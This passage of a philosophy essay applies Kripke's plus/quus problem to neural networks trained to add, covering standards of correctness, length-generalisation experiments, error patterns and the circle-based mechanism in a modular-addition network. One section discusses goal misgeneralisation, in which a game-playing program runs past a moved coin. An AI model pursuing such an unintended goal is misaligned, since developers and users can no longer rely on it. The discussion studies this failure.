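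*Computational Implementation* (2016) contrasts two uses of computational models. In computer science, a model is mainly a blueprint for building something, whereas in cognitive psychology it is a hypothesis about how a creature's mind works. An engineer will usually repair a machine that departs from its blueprint, but a psychologist will revise a model that doesn't match how people behave. The claim that a trained network adds looks more like a hypothesis, in which case an output of 112 refutes it. To treat addition as a standard that the network has failed to meet, we need to say where the standard comes from. It might come from the loss, the developers' intention, the training history, or users' corrections.

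### The loss and the labels

Training reduces the loss, but the loss alone doesn't determine what a network ought to do. The adding and saturating networks both have a loss of 0 on all 3,249 training pairs. If someone adds 68 + 57 to the data with the label 125, the saturating network has a squared error of 13² = 169 on it and the adding network has none. If the label is 112, the errors are reversed. The loss formula measures the distance between an output and a label, and a person has to supply the label.

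Weight decay does not help either, because it favours the adding network in one developer's notation and the saturating network in the other's. It would be absurd for 112 to become correct because a developer had written the same family of functions differently.

The loss can also be a bad guide to mistakes on the training data itself. Suppose Smith, who never carries when she adds, wrote the labels. For 19 + 19 she wrote 28, so a network that returns 38 has a squared error of 100. Her manager would surely tell her to correct the label rather than complain about the network. We judge labels by what they were supposed to record, so the loss cannot be the final standard.

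In language models, the loss is even further from what users want. During the main stage of training, it measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. If most web pages that mention a certain date get it wrong, the model reduces its loss by giving the wrong date a high probability.

### What the developers wanted

The developers' intention is the usual standard for artefacts, and it deals easily with Smith's labels. She wanted sums, so 38 is right and her label is wrong. This standard also explains how two engineers with identical networks can both be right when only one of them calls 112 an error.

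An engineer who wants a network to output sums need not have thought about 68 + 57. If her intention really is about sums, it covers cases that nobody has considered, as does the intention about emails in Wright's example.

However, this standard can change without any change in the network. Suppose the engineer who wanted sums gives up on her calculator, notices that capped addition is what her image software needs, and installs the saturating network there. From then on, 112 is the output she wants. People often put things to new uses, so this is not an objection, but it means that 112 was a mistake only relative to her plans. A pupil who writes 13 after 10 is different, because he was himself trying to add 2, and his answer remains a mistake even if his teacher later loses interest in the series.

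Developers' intentions are also less definite for a general-purpose language model than for an adding network. Hundreds of people may work on the model, and they want it to be useful for tasks that none of them has imagined. They presumably agree that it should add correctly. But if a user asks for a sonnet about her landlord and gets fifteen lines, it may be hard to find an intention of the developers that makes this a mistake. We would more naturally call it a mistake because of what the user asked for.

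### What training selected

Some philosophers explain the content of thoughts by natural selection, an approach known as teleosemantics. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates it with a cat's ability to represent birds. Cats that could represent birds ate better and had more kittens, just as cats with whiskers moved through tight spaces more easily. The ability exists now because of what it did for earlier cats, and this gives it a function it can fail to perform. If a cat pounces on a leaf, we can call this an error because the ability wasn't selected for pouncing on leaves.

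Training resembles selection because gradient steps keep the weight changes that reduce the loss. Burgess's complaint that nobody intends anything in natural selection doesn't apply to training, because the people who train a network have a purpose in mind, as sheepdog breeders do. But the comparison with breeding also suggests that the network's purpose comes from the people who train it.

Even if training history alone can supply a purpose, it supplies none for c, because no training example favoured one value of c over another. The biological analogue is a mutation that made no difference to survival in any environment the animal's ancestors lived in. Weight decay did act on c, but it would have acted the same way whatever the labels were.

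Teleosemantics has a similar difficulty with animals. Cappelen and Dever report Jerry Fodor's objection about frogs, which snap at flies. If all the small, dark, flying things in a frog's surroundings are flies, its evolutionary history seems to fit the concept *small, dark, flying thing* as well as the concept *fly*. A defender can reply that snapping helped the frog's ancestors because flies are nourishing, not because they are small and dark. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't work for a network trained on sums. The network's outputs reduced the loss because they matched the labels, and every gradient step would have been the same whether the person who wrote the labels was adding or performing capped addition.

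Donald Davidson's Swampman raises another problem. Swampman is an exact duplicate of a person, produced by a freak accident, so he has no evolutionary history and, on this view, no thoughts. The same problem arises for real networks, because anyone can type c = 1 into a file and get a network identical to one that reached c = 1 through training. If the history of training set the standard, only the trained one could make mistakes, even though a customer who bought both to add up bills would find both faulty.

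Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever corresponds to survival for the system itself, or from the goals of the people and the system taken together, though they do not commit themselves to teleosemantics. These sources can conflict. They discuss wasps whose handlers use sugar to train them to fly towards the smell of explosives. A wasp that ignores a bomb and finds a bowl of sugar has done badly by its handlers' standard but rather well by its own. A saturating network might similarly survive, in the sense that people keep copying and running it, because it is useful for brightening pixels.

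### Correction by users

Users might also set the standard by the outputs they accept and reject. Kripke's sceptical solution, which licenses talk of meaning through agreement with a community, suggests this approach. A shopkeeper who sees 112 for 68 + 57 will complain, and her complaint may become a new training example with the label 125. The derivative of the squared error with respect to c, which was 0 for all the old pairs, is now

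2 · (112 − 125) · (−13) = 338

With a step size of 0.001, c falls from 1 to 0.662 and the output rises to about 116.4. A few more steps bring the output close to 125. The network will then also give nearly the right sum for 500 + 500, although nobody has corrected its answer to that problem.

People can use correction to impose a standard on cases that the original data left open. But if a photographer had supplied the label 112 instead of the shopkeeper's, the error would have been 0 and c would not have changed. The training program uses both labels the same way, so correction does not determine whose label ought to count. This is Buechner's question about which user gets to stipulate. An ordinary answer is that the shopkeeper is entitled to sums if the seller advertised an adding machine.

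Users' corrections cannot define the right answer, however, because users make mistakes too. If Smith were the only user, she would reject 38 for 19 + 19. We would say her correction had made the network worse, which makes sense only if the standard is something other than what she accepts. It is better to treat corrections as evidence of what users want, and Smith still wants the sum.

### The engineer's own plus

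The best candidate for what makes an output a mistake is therefore the developer's or user's intention that the network give sums. This intention explains why the labels were what they were and why anyone corrects an output. But Kripke's question then applies to the person who has the intention. The engineer has thought about only finitely many sums. Her specification may read "return x + y", but the sceptic will ask what she means by "+". Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. A person will answer "multiplying", but we still have to explain what makes that word stand for multiplication.

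One difficulty about people, that some numbers are too large for them to add, matters less when the standard is for a network. A network can take only finitely many inputs, and a person could work through any one of them. If each digit takes up one token, a context window of 150,000 tokens holds two 50,000-digit numbers and their sum. A person could add them in about 70 hours, at five seconds per column. The engineer therefore has some disposition about every sum the network can take, and functions that differ from addition only for numbers too large for the engineer to add set the same standard for the network as addition does.

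The error problem remains, because almost anyone would make slips in 50,000 columns. The engineer would want the network to give the sum, not to reproduce her slips, and we still need a fact that makes this true of her. A non-reductionist will say it is a basic fact about what she intends. Anyone who accepts that answer for people can extend it to the network, whose standard of correctness then comes from her intention. The network's weights contain no alternative for those who reject it.

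### Whether a language model can get a sum wrong

If the sentences a language model prints have meanings, those meanings could make them true or false whatever the model's developers wanted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these sentences mean nothing. They argue that words and sentences are only sounds or marks, which people could interpret in endless ways, and that a speaker's intentions fix the interpretation on each occasion. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she means the animal if that is what she has in mind, even if everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. They hold that language models lack such intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "68 + 57 = 112" has not stated anything, so its output is not a false statement.

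These intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a speaker have concepts that correspond to words and explain their use. They give several reasons to think a model has no such concepts. It works on numerical codes for tokens, and the code for "bat" is the same for the animal and the cricket bat. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its vectors (the lists of numbers it works with) marks them as standing for language. Finally, training rewards the model only for predicting tokens.

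The point about "bat" holds only for the vector with which the model starts. Later layers combine that vector with those of earlier words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a passage about caves and a passage about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that these vectors, like the words, are open to many interpretations. But so are patterns of activity in a brain, and they need to explain why Sita's concepts are any less open to interpretation.

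Their opponents often appeal to the history of words. Someone who reads online that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, says something false about Peano even if she knows nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer to Peano in the same way, because its training text comes from people who used the name for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Kripke pointed out that a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

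Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had produced the training text, and the text had the same statistical properties, the model would plausibly have ended up with the same weights and outputs. To adapt this to Kripke's example, suppose that everyone who wrote the training text had meant by "+" a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers larger than any in the text. The text and the weights would have been the same. This is a good reason to think that the weights don't fix what "+" means. It doesn't show that the model's "+" means nothing, because anyone who thinks meaning depends on history will expect "+" to mean different things in identical models with different histories.

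This dispute has limited bearing on the question of mistakes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that users give the outputs an "ersatz meaning", as someone might read a sentence in a trail an ant happened to leave in the sand. A shopkeeper who reads the model's "112" as a number of dollars will charge $13 too little. On their view, the mistake is in her reading, not in the model, but she has the same reason to stop relying on the model.

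### Machine-written proofs

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, take the standard for granted and ask whether we can know that a language model meets it. They suppose that models become as reliable at proving theorems as we could want. Even then, a model has learned from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a concept that differs from the mathematicians' in some case nobody has checked. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. They also do not assume that the model follows any rule. A random number generator could produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 by chance, which would accord with "add 2" without making 16 any more likely to come next.

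Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's record can't by itself give us mathematical justification for its results. They compare this record with the Miller–Rabin test, which can show with as high a probability as we like that a number is prime, but which mathematicians don't accept as a proof. They describe their argument as "targeted", unlike a sceptical argument, which would count against everyone. They argue that although a human colleague could also have a deviant concept of addition, people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way, whereas language models have already made strange and unpredictable errors.

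This reply makes the argument depend on how models actually behave. Much of the evidence that Tanswell and Berg cite comes from GPT-4, released in 2023, and they acknowledge that later models do much better. They also want the conclusion to hold however reliable models become. But as the strange errors disappear, we lose much of the reason to expect deviance from a model and not from a colleague. The difference in biology would remain a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely deviance is.

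People can check a model's proofs, but Tanswell and Berg argue that people are bad at watching for rare errors, and that a model's errors are especially hard to find because they can occur in routine steps that no competent mathematician would get wrong, in prose that sounds authoritative. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but if a language model translated the proof into that language, the translation might be deviant. This is a worry when the checker rejects a proof, since the fault may lie in the translation. It is much less serious when a mathematician has written the formal statement of the theorem herself and the checker accepts a proof of it, because the checker tests each step against rules that people chose, whatever concepts the model used to produce it.

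### Misgeneralised goals

Tanswell and Berg note that their problem resembles AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some philosophers who draw on Wittgenstein's later work go further and treat alignment as a problem about following rules. They hold that an instruction never fully determines how to carry it out, even between people, and that we understand one another's instructions because we share training, habits and a culture. They conclude that more precise programming helps only up to a point, and that developers should also train systems on many examples of how people carry out instructions in ordinary situations. These philosophers count a system as misaligned when its behaviour differs from what people expect, whether or not it has goals or values of its own.

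This is sensible advice for developers, and it avoids disputes about whether machines have intentions, but expectations are not quite the right standard. If Smith miscalculates 19 + 19, an adding network that outputs 38 defies her expectation but still gives her the answer she wanted. Appealing to the expectations of a whole community faces the same problem, because a community can also be wrong about a long sum.

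Researchers in AI safety use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which a trained system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a program might learn to play a video game in which there is always a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When a developer moves the coin, the program runs skilfully past it to the right-hand end. This counts as misgeneralisation only because the developer wanted the program to get the coin. Its training fitted the goal of reaching the right-hand end just as well, and by that goal it has generalised perfectly.

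Cappelen and Dever make the same point about a network that people use to detect stop signs. A few pieces of coloured tape that would not confuse any driver can make such a network fail to respond to a sign. People call this misclassification, which is correct only if the network was a stop sign detector. It may instead have been detecting some complicated property of the pixels that most of the stop signs in its training pictures happened to share, in which case it was right about the taped sign, which lacks that property. A driver who was relying on the network to stop the car would still have every reason to call its output a mistake, whichever property it was detecting.

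## What networks do on sums longer than their training data

A network learns to add from a finite set of examples. If the longest training numbers have six digits, the data fit addition, but they also fit countless functions that depart from it at seven. Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers can measure it by testing the network on longer sums and checking its answers, because they have already decided that addition is the function they want. The adding and saturating networks agreed on small sums because somebody chose their weights by hand. Experiments with longer sums show how networks behave when they learn their weights from training.

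### Seven digits after training on six

Barman and colleagues connect such experiments directly with Kripke's argument. They trained existing language models on 50,000 generated additions with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested each model on 2,000 sums within the training range, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right (exact match). The percentages are averages over three random initialisations.

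| Model and number format | Longest training numbers | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, ordinary text | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus-style positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
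| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

The column decoder is an added component that receives the digits lined up in columns and writes the answer from the units leftwards. Abacus-style positions encode which column each digit belongs to, but not how to carry. Both aids helped a good deal, though accuracy still fell. Barman and colleagues take the Abacus result to show that networks of this kind can handle longer sums. They attribute the models' errors to having learned regularities tied to the training range rather than the rule of addition.

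They also used probes on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. A probe is a simple formula fitted to a network's internal numbers to test whether it can recover a particular piece of information from them. Here the information was a residue, the remainder after dividing by a number such as 10. A number's remainder after division by 10 is its last digit. After ordinary training, the probes recovered the last digits of the two numbers being added 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Training with extra numerical features raised the rate for the sum's last digit to 84.8%. Yet the improved model still got only 26.65% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than those in training, and 0.10% when they were three or four digits longer.

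Barman and colleagues conclude that better internal access to numerical information is not enough for a model to solve longer sums. This is fair, but they only probed numbers up to 999, which are within the training range of up to 15 digits, so the probes do not show the model's internal state when it fails. They also acknowledge that longer sums test both representing longer numerals and adding them, and that the probes do not fully separate these abilities.

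### Models that have the rule in front of them

Barman and colleagues gave models a digit-by-digit procedure for addition, rather than leaving them to infer the rule from examples, and the models still did worse on longer sums. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0% over the same range.

However, Qwen3-32B carried out the procedure correctly for only 24 of the five-digit sums it got right. At each step it had to cross off the last digit of each number, work out the carry, and add a digit to the answer. It crossed off digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 into the answer at every step, so the last line of its written steps would have returned 100,000, but it then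 gave the correct sum, 96,460. Over all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the value its last line would have returned.

The fall from 90% to 39% therefore measures how well the model's own way of adding works on longer sums, and is a poor guide to how accurate the model would be if it actually carried out the rule. The prompt may still have helped, since at 35 digits the model got only 26% right when asked for the sum alone and 14% when asked to work step by step without the rule.

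Other experiments in the paper separate knowing a formula from calculating with it. In one, Qwen3-32B produced a correct general formula for 191 of 214 school word problems. Using these formulas with new quantities, it got 181 right answers when the quantities were of ordinary size, but only 90 when the largest had 13 digits. The formulas were correct in both cases, so the extra failures must have come from the calculation. On 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, each with the relevant criterion supplied, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 80% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 69%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, when guessing would have got about half right, and gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

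### Learning in the limit

One might object that a learner only needs to be right eventually, not after any particular number of examples. In the theory of learning in the limit, a learner receives an endless series of examples and can revise its guess after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point. Suppose the question is whether an endless table for "+" always gives the sum. The learner can start by guessing yes and switch permanently to no if it finds an exception. Its guess is then right from the start if the table has no exceptions, and otherwise becomes right when it reaches the first one.

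Barman and colleagues reply that this assumes that terms keep a constant meaning as the examples accumulate, which the sceptic disputes. The learner has to compare each new entry with the sum, and the sceptic asks what made "the sum" mean one thing rather than another. This is a good reply to anyone who offers learning in the limit as a solution to Kripke's problem. It matters less for a trained network, because the developers have fixed what they will count as correct. The theory is still of little use here, because training stops. If the training data contain no seven-digit numbers, they don't contain the exception that would correct the network, just as no small sum ever changed the weight c.

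The learner's policy of assuming yes until an exception appears is a rule that a model can be asked to follow. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Stating the policy in the prompt improved its accuracy on short and medium-length lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. In a related experiment, Barman and colleagues trained small networks to write a running verdict after each number. These networks handled longer lists than networks trained only on the answers, but they also failed once the lists were long enough.

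### Networks that part company

Networks trained on the same data can also treat new kinds of cases differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification.

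In a more recent experiment, described in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on addition sums of up to 35 digits and tested them at 40. The networks wrote their answers backwards and used hints that marked each digit's position, both of which make longer sums easier. Runs at the same network size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded at 40 digits and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were in the successful cluster more often.

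This affects how to read an average over three runs. The 34.20% for Qwen3-0.6B with Abacus-style positions could come from three mediocre networks, or from one that adds longer numbers almost perfectly and two that hardly ever get them right. In the first case it would be reasonable to claim that training did not produce the rule, but in the second that claim would be false of one network.

Repeated training runs can also show that a failure is not just bad luck. The 2026 paper *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* describes tasks on which theory predicts that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, will not generalise to longer inputs. The networks were trained on strings of at most 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Even the best runs, which were perfect within the training range, consistently failed on longer strings.

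Addition does not seem to be such a task. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new units directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, without training them. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, but the altered models correctly answered every test sum up to 30 digits. When the experimenters instead trained one of the models on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. So such a network can have weights that let it add much longer numbers, but training on short sums did not produce them.

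### What follows from a collapse

Barman and colleagues argue that a model with the rule of addition should extend it to longer numbers, or at worst lose accuracy gradually as its memory or precision runs out. They expect a model without the rule to collapse, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But no such prediction follows from Kripke's argument. His speaker correctly answers 125, and the sceptic's question would be just as pressing if the speaker kept giving correct sums for ever. How a network will handle seven-digit numbers is a question about inferring new cases from past ones, as in Hume's problem of induction, and we can answer it by testing the network.

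A wrong answer shows that the network doesn't give the sum for every input it can take, but the network may still have learned a rule, possibly one that someone could state. The saturating network, for example, gets every sum above 112 wrong but still computes a definite function.

A network's failure on long sums doesn't by itself show that it lacks the rule of addition, since people who have the rule fail on long sums too. *Categorical and continuous* reports that people are slower and make more errors when a sum requires carrying. Psychologists attribute this to the load on working memory, according to *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*. Someone who makes an average of one slip per 200 columns will get about 78% of 50-digit sums right but fewer than 1% of 1,000-digit sums. Nobody would conclude from this that they mean something different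 by "+" when the numbers are long.

Linguists and psychologists follow Noam Chomsky in distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Chaz Firestone's argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails through anxiety. They complain that language model researchers worry almost exclusively about the first kind of case. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that a failure shows that a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system having it.

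Slips adding up over more columns could explain a person's errors on longer sums, but they do not explain SmolLM-135M's. The model got 94.67% of sums right within its training range. If a typical sum there had four or five columns, a slip in about 1.2% of columns would account for the errors. At that rate, it should still have got around 90% of eight-digit sums right. It averaged 15.85% on sums of seven and eight digits, so something else must have gone wrong at the edge of the training range.

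A model that has never seen a seventh digit may match up the wrong digits but still add each column and carry correctly. The Abacus result makes this plausible, since column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on slightly longer sums from 0% to 72.85% without any help with carrying. But the labels were present during training, so the model may also have learned a different way of adding. A better test would leave the weights alone and change only how the sum is presented. If a network fails on a long sum but gets it right when commas mark off the digits, it is reasonable to say that it could add and had matched up the wrong digits.

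### Telling a slip from another rule

The wrong answers are often more informative than their number. Anyone who knows that Smith never carries can predict her wrong answers. So a claim that a network follows some other rule should come with a rival function that predicts its wrong answers on new sums. Slips can't be predicted this way, but they should be scattered and more common in sums with more steps where a slip is easy. We can't tell from Barman and colleagues' results for longer sums whether the network is following another rule or making slips, because exact match scores an answer with one wrong digit the same as an answer with every digit wrong.

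Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers in *AI-rithmetic*. They asked seven models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and told them to write just the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives an answer that begins 5,679. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

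Mistakes on the close carries look like slips. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. If a model has the same small chance p of error at each one, it should get all 15 right with probability (1 − p)¹⁵ and make its first mistake on close carry number i + 1 with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results often nearly matched these predictions, and Gemma 3 27B matched them best, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

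The misalignments are more regular. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and it receives digits in groups of three, with any left over in a shorter group at the end. According to Bie and colleagues, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators grouped the digits from the right. Adding separators doesn't change the model's weights, so this is good evidence that some of GPT-4's errors came from how the digits were grouped.

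Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain declining accuracy by small errors that build up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy on numbers of c digits is

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A fairly abrupt fall can therefore occur without any change of method. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, including tasks for which the prompt supplied the algorithm, so failure to find a rule was not the explanation there. It doesn't rescue SmolLM-135M, however. A model with 95% accuracy at six digits should still manage about 81% at eight.

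The formula also failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy was erratic. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a particular procedure and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted again. They suggest that the model had been using different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. Of these results, this is perhaps the closest to a real quus, though different algorithms can compute the same function and differ only in how often they produce errors.

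Even a highly regular error need not come from another rule. In the counting experiments of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash began to make mistakes once a list was long enough, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. It seems more natural to say that the model had usually lost a hundred while counting than that it was computing a different function, because the other 15 errors did not fit the pattern and the last digit was right in 49 of its 56 answers past that length. People make similar mistakes. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, an unexpectedly high proportion of university-educated adults, none of whom had a calculation disorder, changed the thousands when they should have changed the hundreds at the end of a series of additions.

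No pattern of errors can establish by itself which function a network ought to compute. With greedy decoding and a fixed number format, a network that gets a sum wrong will give the same wrong answer every time it is given that sum. Its errors are random only in how they are scattered among the sums, and the complete list of its outputs, errors included, is a function that it computes without fail. We describe the list as addition with mistakes because that description is much shorter and because we wanted the network to add. Someone still asking which function it ought to compute can't rely on either reason.

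### The strongest models in 2026

Barman and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models with public weights, none with more than 70 billion weights, and switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning. The leading commercial models are now far better at long sums. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave several of them 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning at a high setting, on 31 October 2026.

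| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Mohsenvand was comparing these models with his own system. He ran each problem only once, so small differences between the models mean little. Many of the failures at 1,000 digits were unfinished answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens in 17 of its 18 failures, and Gemini 4 Argon in 8 of its 11. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers with between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

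GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes in sums totalling 28,800 columns, which is presumably better than most people would do with pencil and paper. If people can slip and still mean addition, a few errors at this rate are no evidence that the model has learned some other function. But these results do not strictly measure length generalisation, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the sums in the training data were.

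Access to tools makes the results even harder to interpret. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program and copied out the result, and its remaining errors came from failing to use the program or miscopying its answer. Such a system can be reliable on long sums even if its weights contain no general way of adding.

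Written working helps because it breaks a long sum into short steps, but the network has more earlier text to process at each step. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares ordinary written reasoning with a method that solves each subproblem in a fresh context. Both were nearly perfect within the training range. On longer calculations, the accuracy of ordinary reasoning fell sharply, while the recursive method stayed accurate until the subproblems became longer than those in training.

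Mohsenvand takes this idea to its limit. In his system, an ordinary program lays out the sum as on paper and passes one column at a time to a small network, which takes two digits and a carry and returns the column's total. Each digit can be 0 to 9 or blank, and the carry can be 1 or blank, so there are only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. The network was right on all 242, and Mohsenvand proves that a network that meets this condition will be right on sums of any length, provided the program works correctly.

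He also proves that no finite set of tests is enough if each step can read the steps before it, as in ordinary written reasoning. He constructs networks that look up the right answer but also give a wrong answer a score that rises as the text gets longer. For any finite set of tests, there is such a network in which the wrong answer scores higher than the right one only after the longest test, so the network behaves like quus with a boundary just beyond that test.

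In Mohsenvand's own system, then, a finite record of behaviour does settle what the network will do on untested sums, because something other than the record has already excluded the rivals, just as it had when a single query settled c. The 242 checks cover 68 + 57 and every longer sum only because the network receives no information about a sum's length. Mohsenvand knows this from writing the program that hides the other columns, not from the tests.

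## What the mechanism inside a network shows

Mohsenvand designed his system, so he could rely on its structure. Nobody designs the internal structure of an ordinary trained network, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability can try to work out after training how it gets its answers. If they find the procedure a network uses to add, they might seem to have found the kind of fact about it that Kripke's sceptic could not find about the speaker.

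### Adding on a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that adds modulo 113. The correct answer is the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more, so 68 + 57 gives 125 − 113 = 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 30% of the possible pairs. It had one attention layer, which combines information about the two numbers, followed by 512 ReLU units. At first the network got only the training pairs right. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right, an abrupt change that researchers call grokking.

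Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights and found that the network adds by turning points around circles:

1. For a frequency k, the network represents each number n by cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. When k is 14, the point for 68 is 48/113 of a turn from the start, leaving out whole turns, and the point for 57 is 7/113 of a turn from it.
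2. The attention layer and the ReLU units combine these coordinates, approximately as in the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at 48/113 + 7/113 = 55/113 of a turn.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c has the same point on the circle and less than 1 otherwise. The point for 12 is at 55/113 of a turn, so 12 scores 1.
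4. The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

A single frequency would hardly be enough, because on the circle for frequency 14, the neighbours of 12 are 4 and 20, which score almost as well. The other frequencies put the numbers in a different order around the circle, so a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. Some of the scores for 68 + 57 are below, with all five frequencies counted equally for simplicity.

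| Possible answer | Score on frequency 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 4 or 20 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 28 or 109 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.672 | −0.43 |

Cosine waves at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the real network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing everything else instead reduced the loss by 70%, so the remaining variation was slightly harming performance. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change.

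### What a complete table leaves open

The network accepts only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so a computer can run all of them. Nanda and colleagues tested every pair they had not used in training. Even a single quus-like exception would appear in a full table of the outputs. Nobody has to extrapolate from a finite record to a new case, because the table covers every possible input.

The table would be just as complete if the network had memorised every entry instead of using circles, and Mohsenvand's 242 checks were complete for the same reason. The circles explain why the network gives these answers, and they can also shorten the checking. In the simplified procedure, a wrong answer's score depends only on its distance from the right one. There are 112 such distances, and the highest score for any of them is 2.59, against 5 for the right answer. Checking 112 distances therefore proves the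 procedure correct for all 12,769 pairs. Proving the same about the real network would also require showing that its departures from the formulas never let a wrong answer score as high as the right one.

The sceptic can point out that the table also fits functions that differ from addition modulo 113 for larger numbers. But the network cannot take such numbers as input, just as a language model cannot take sums that are too long for its context window.

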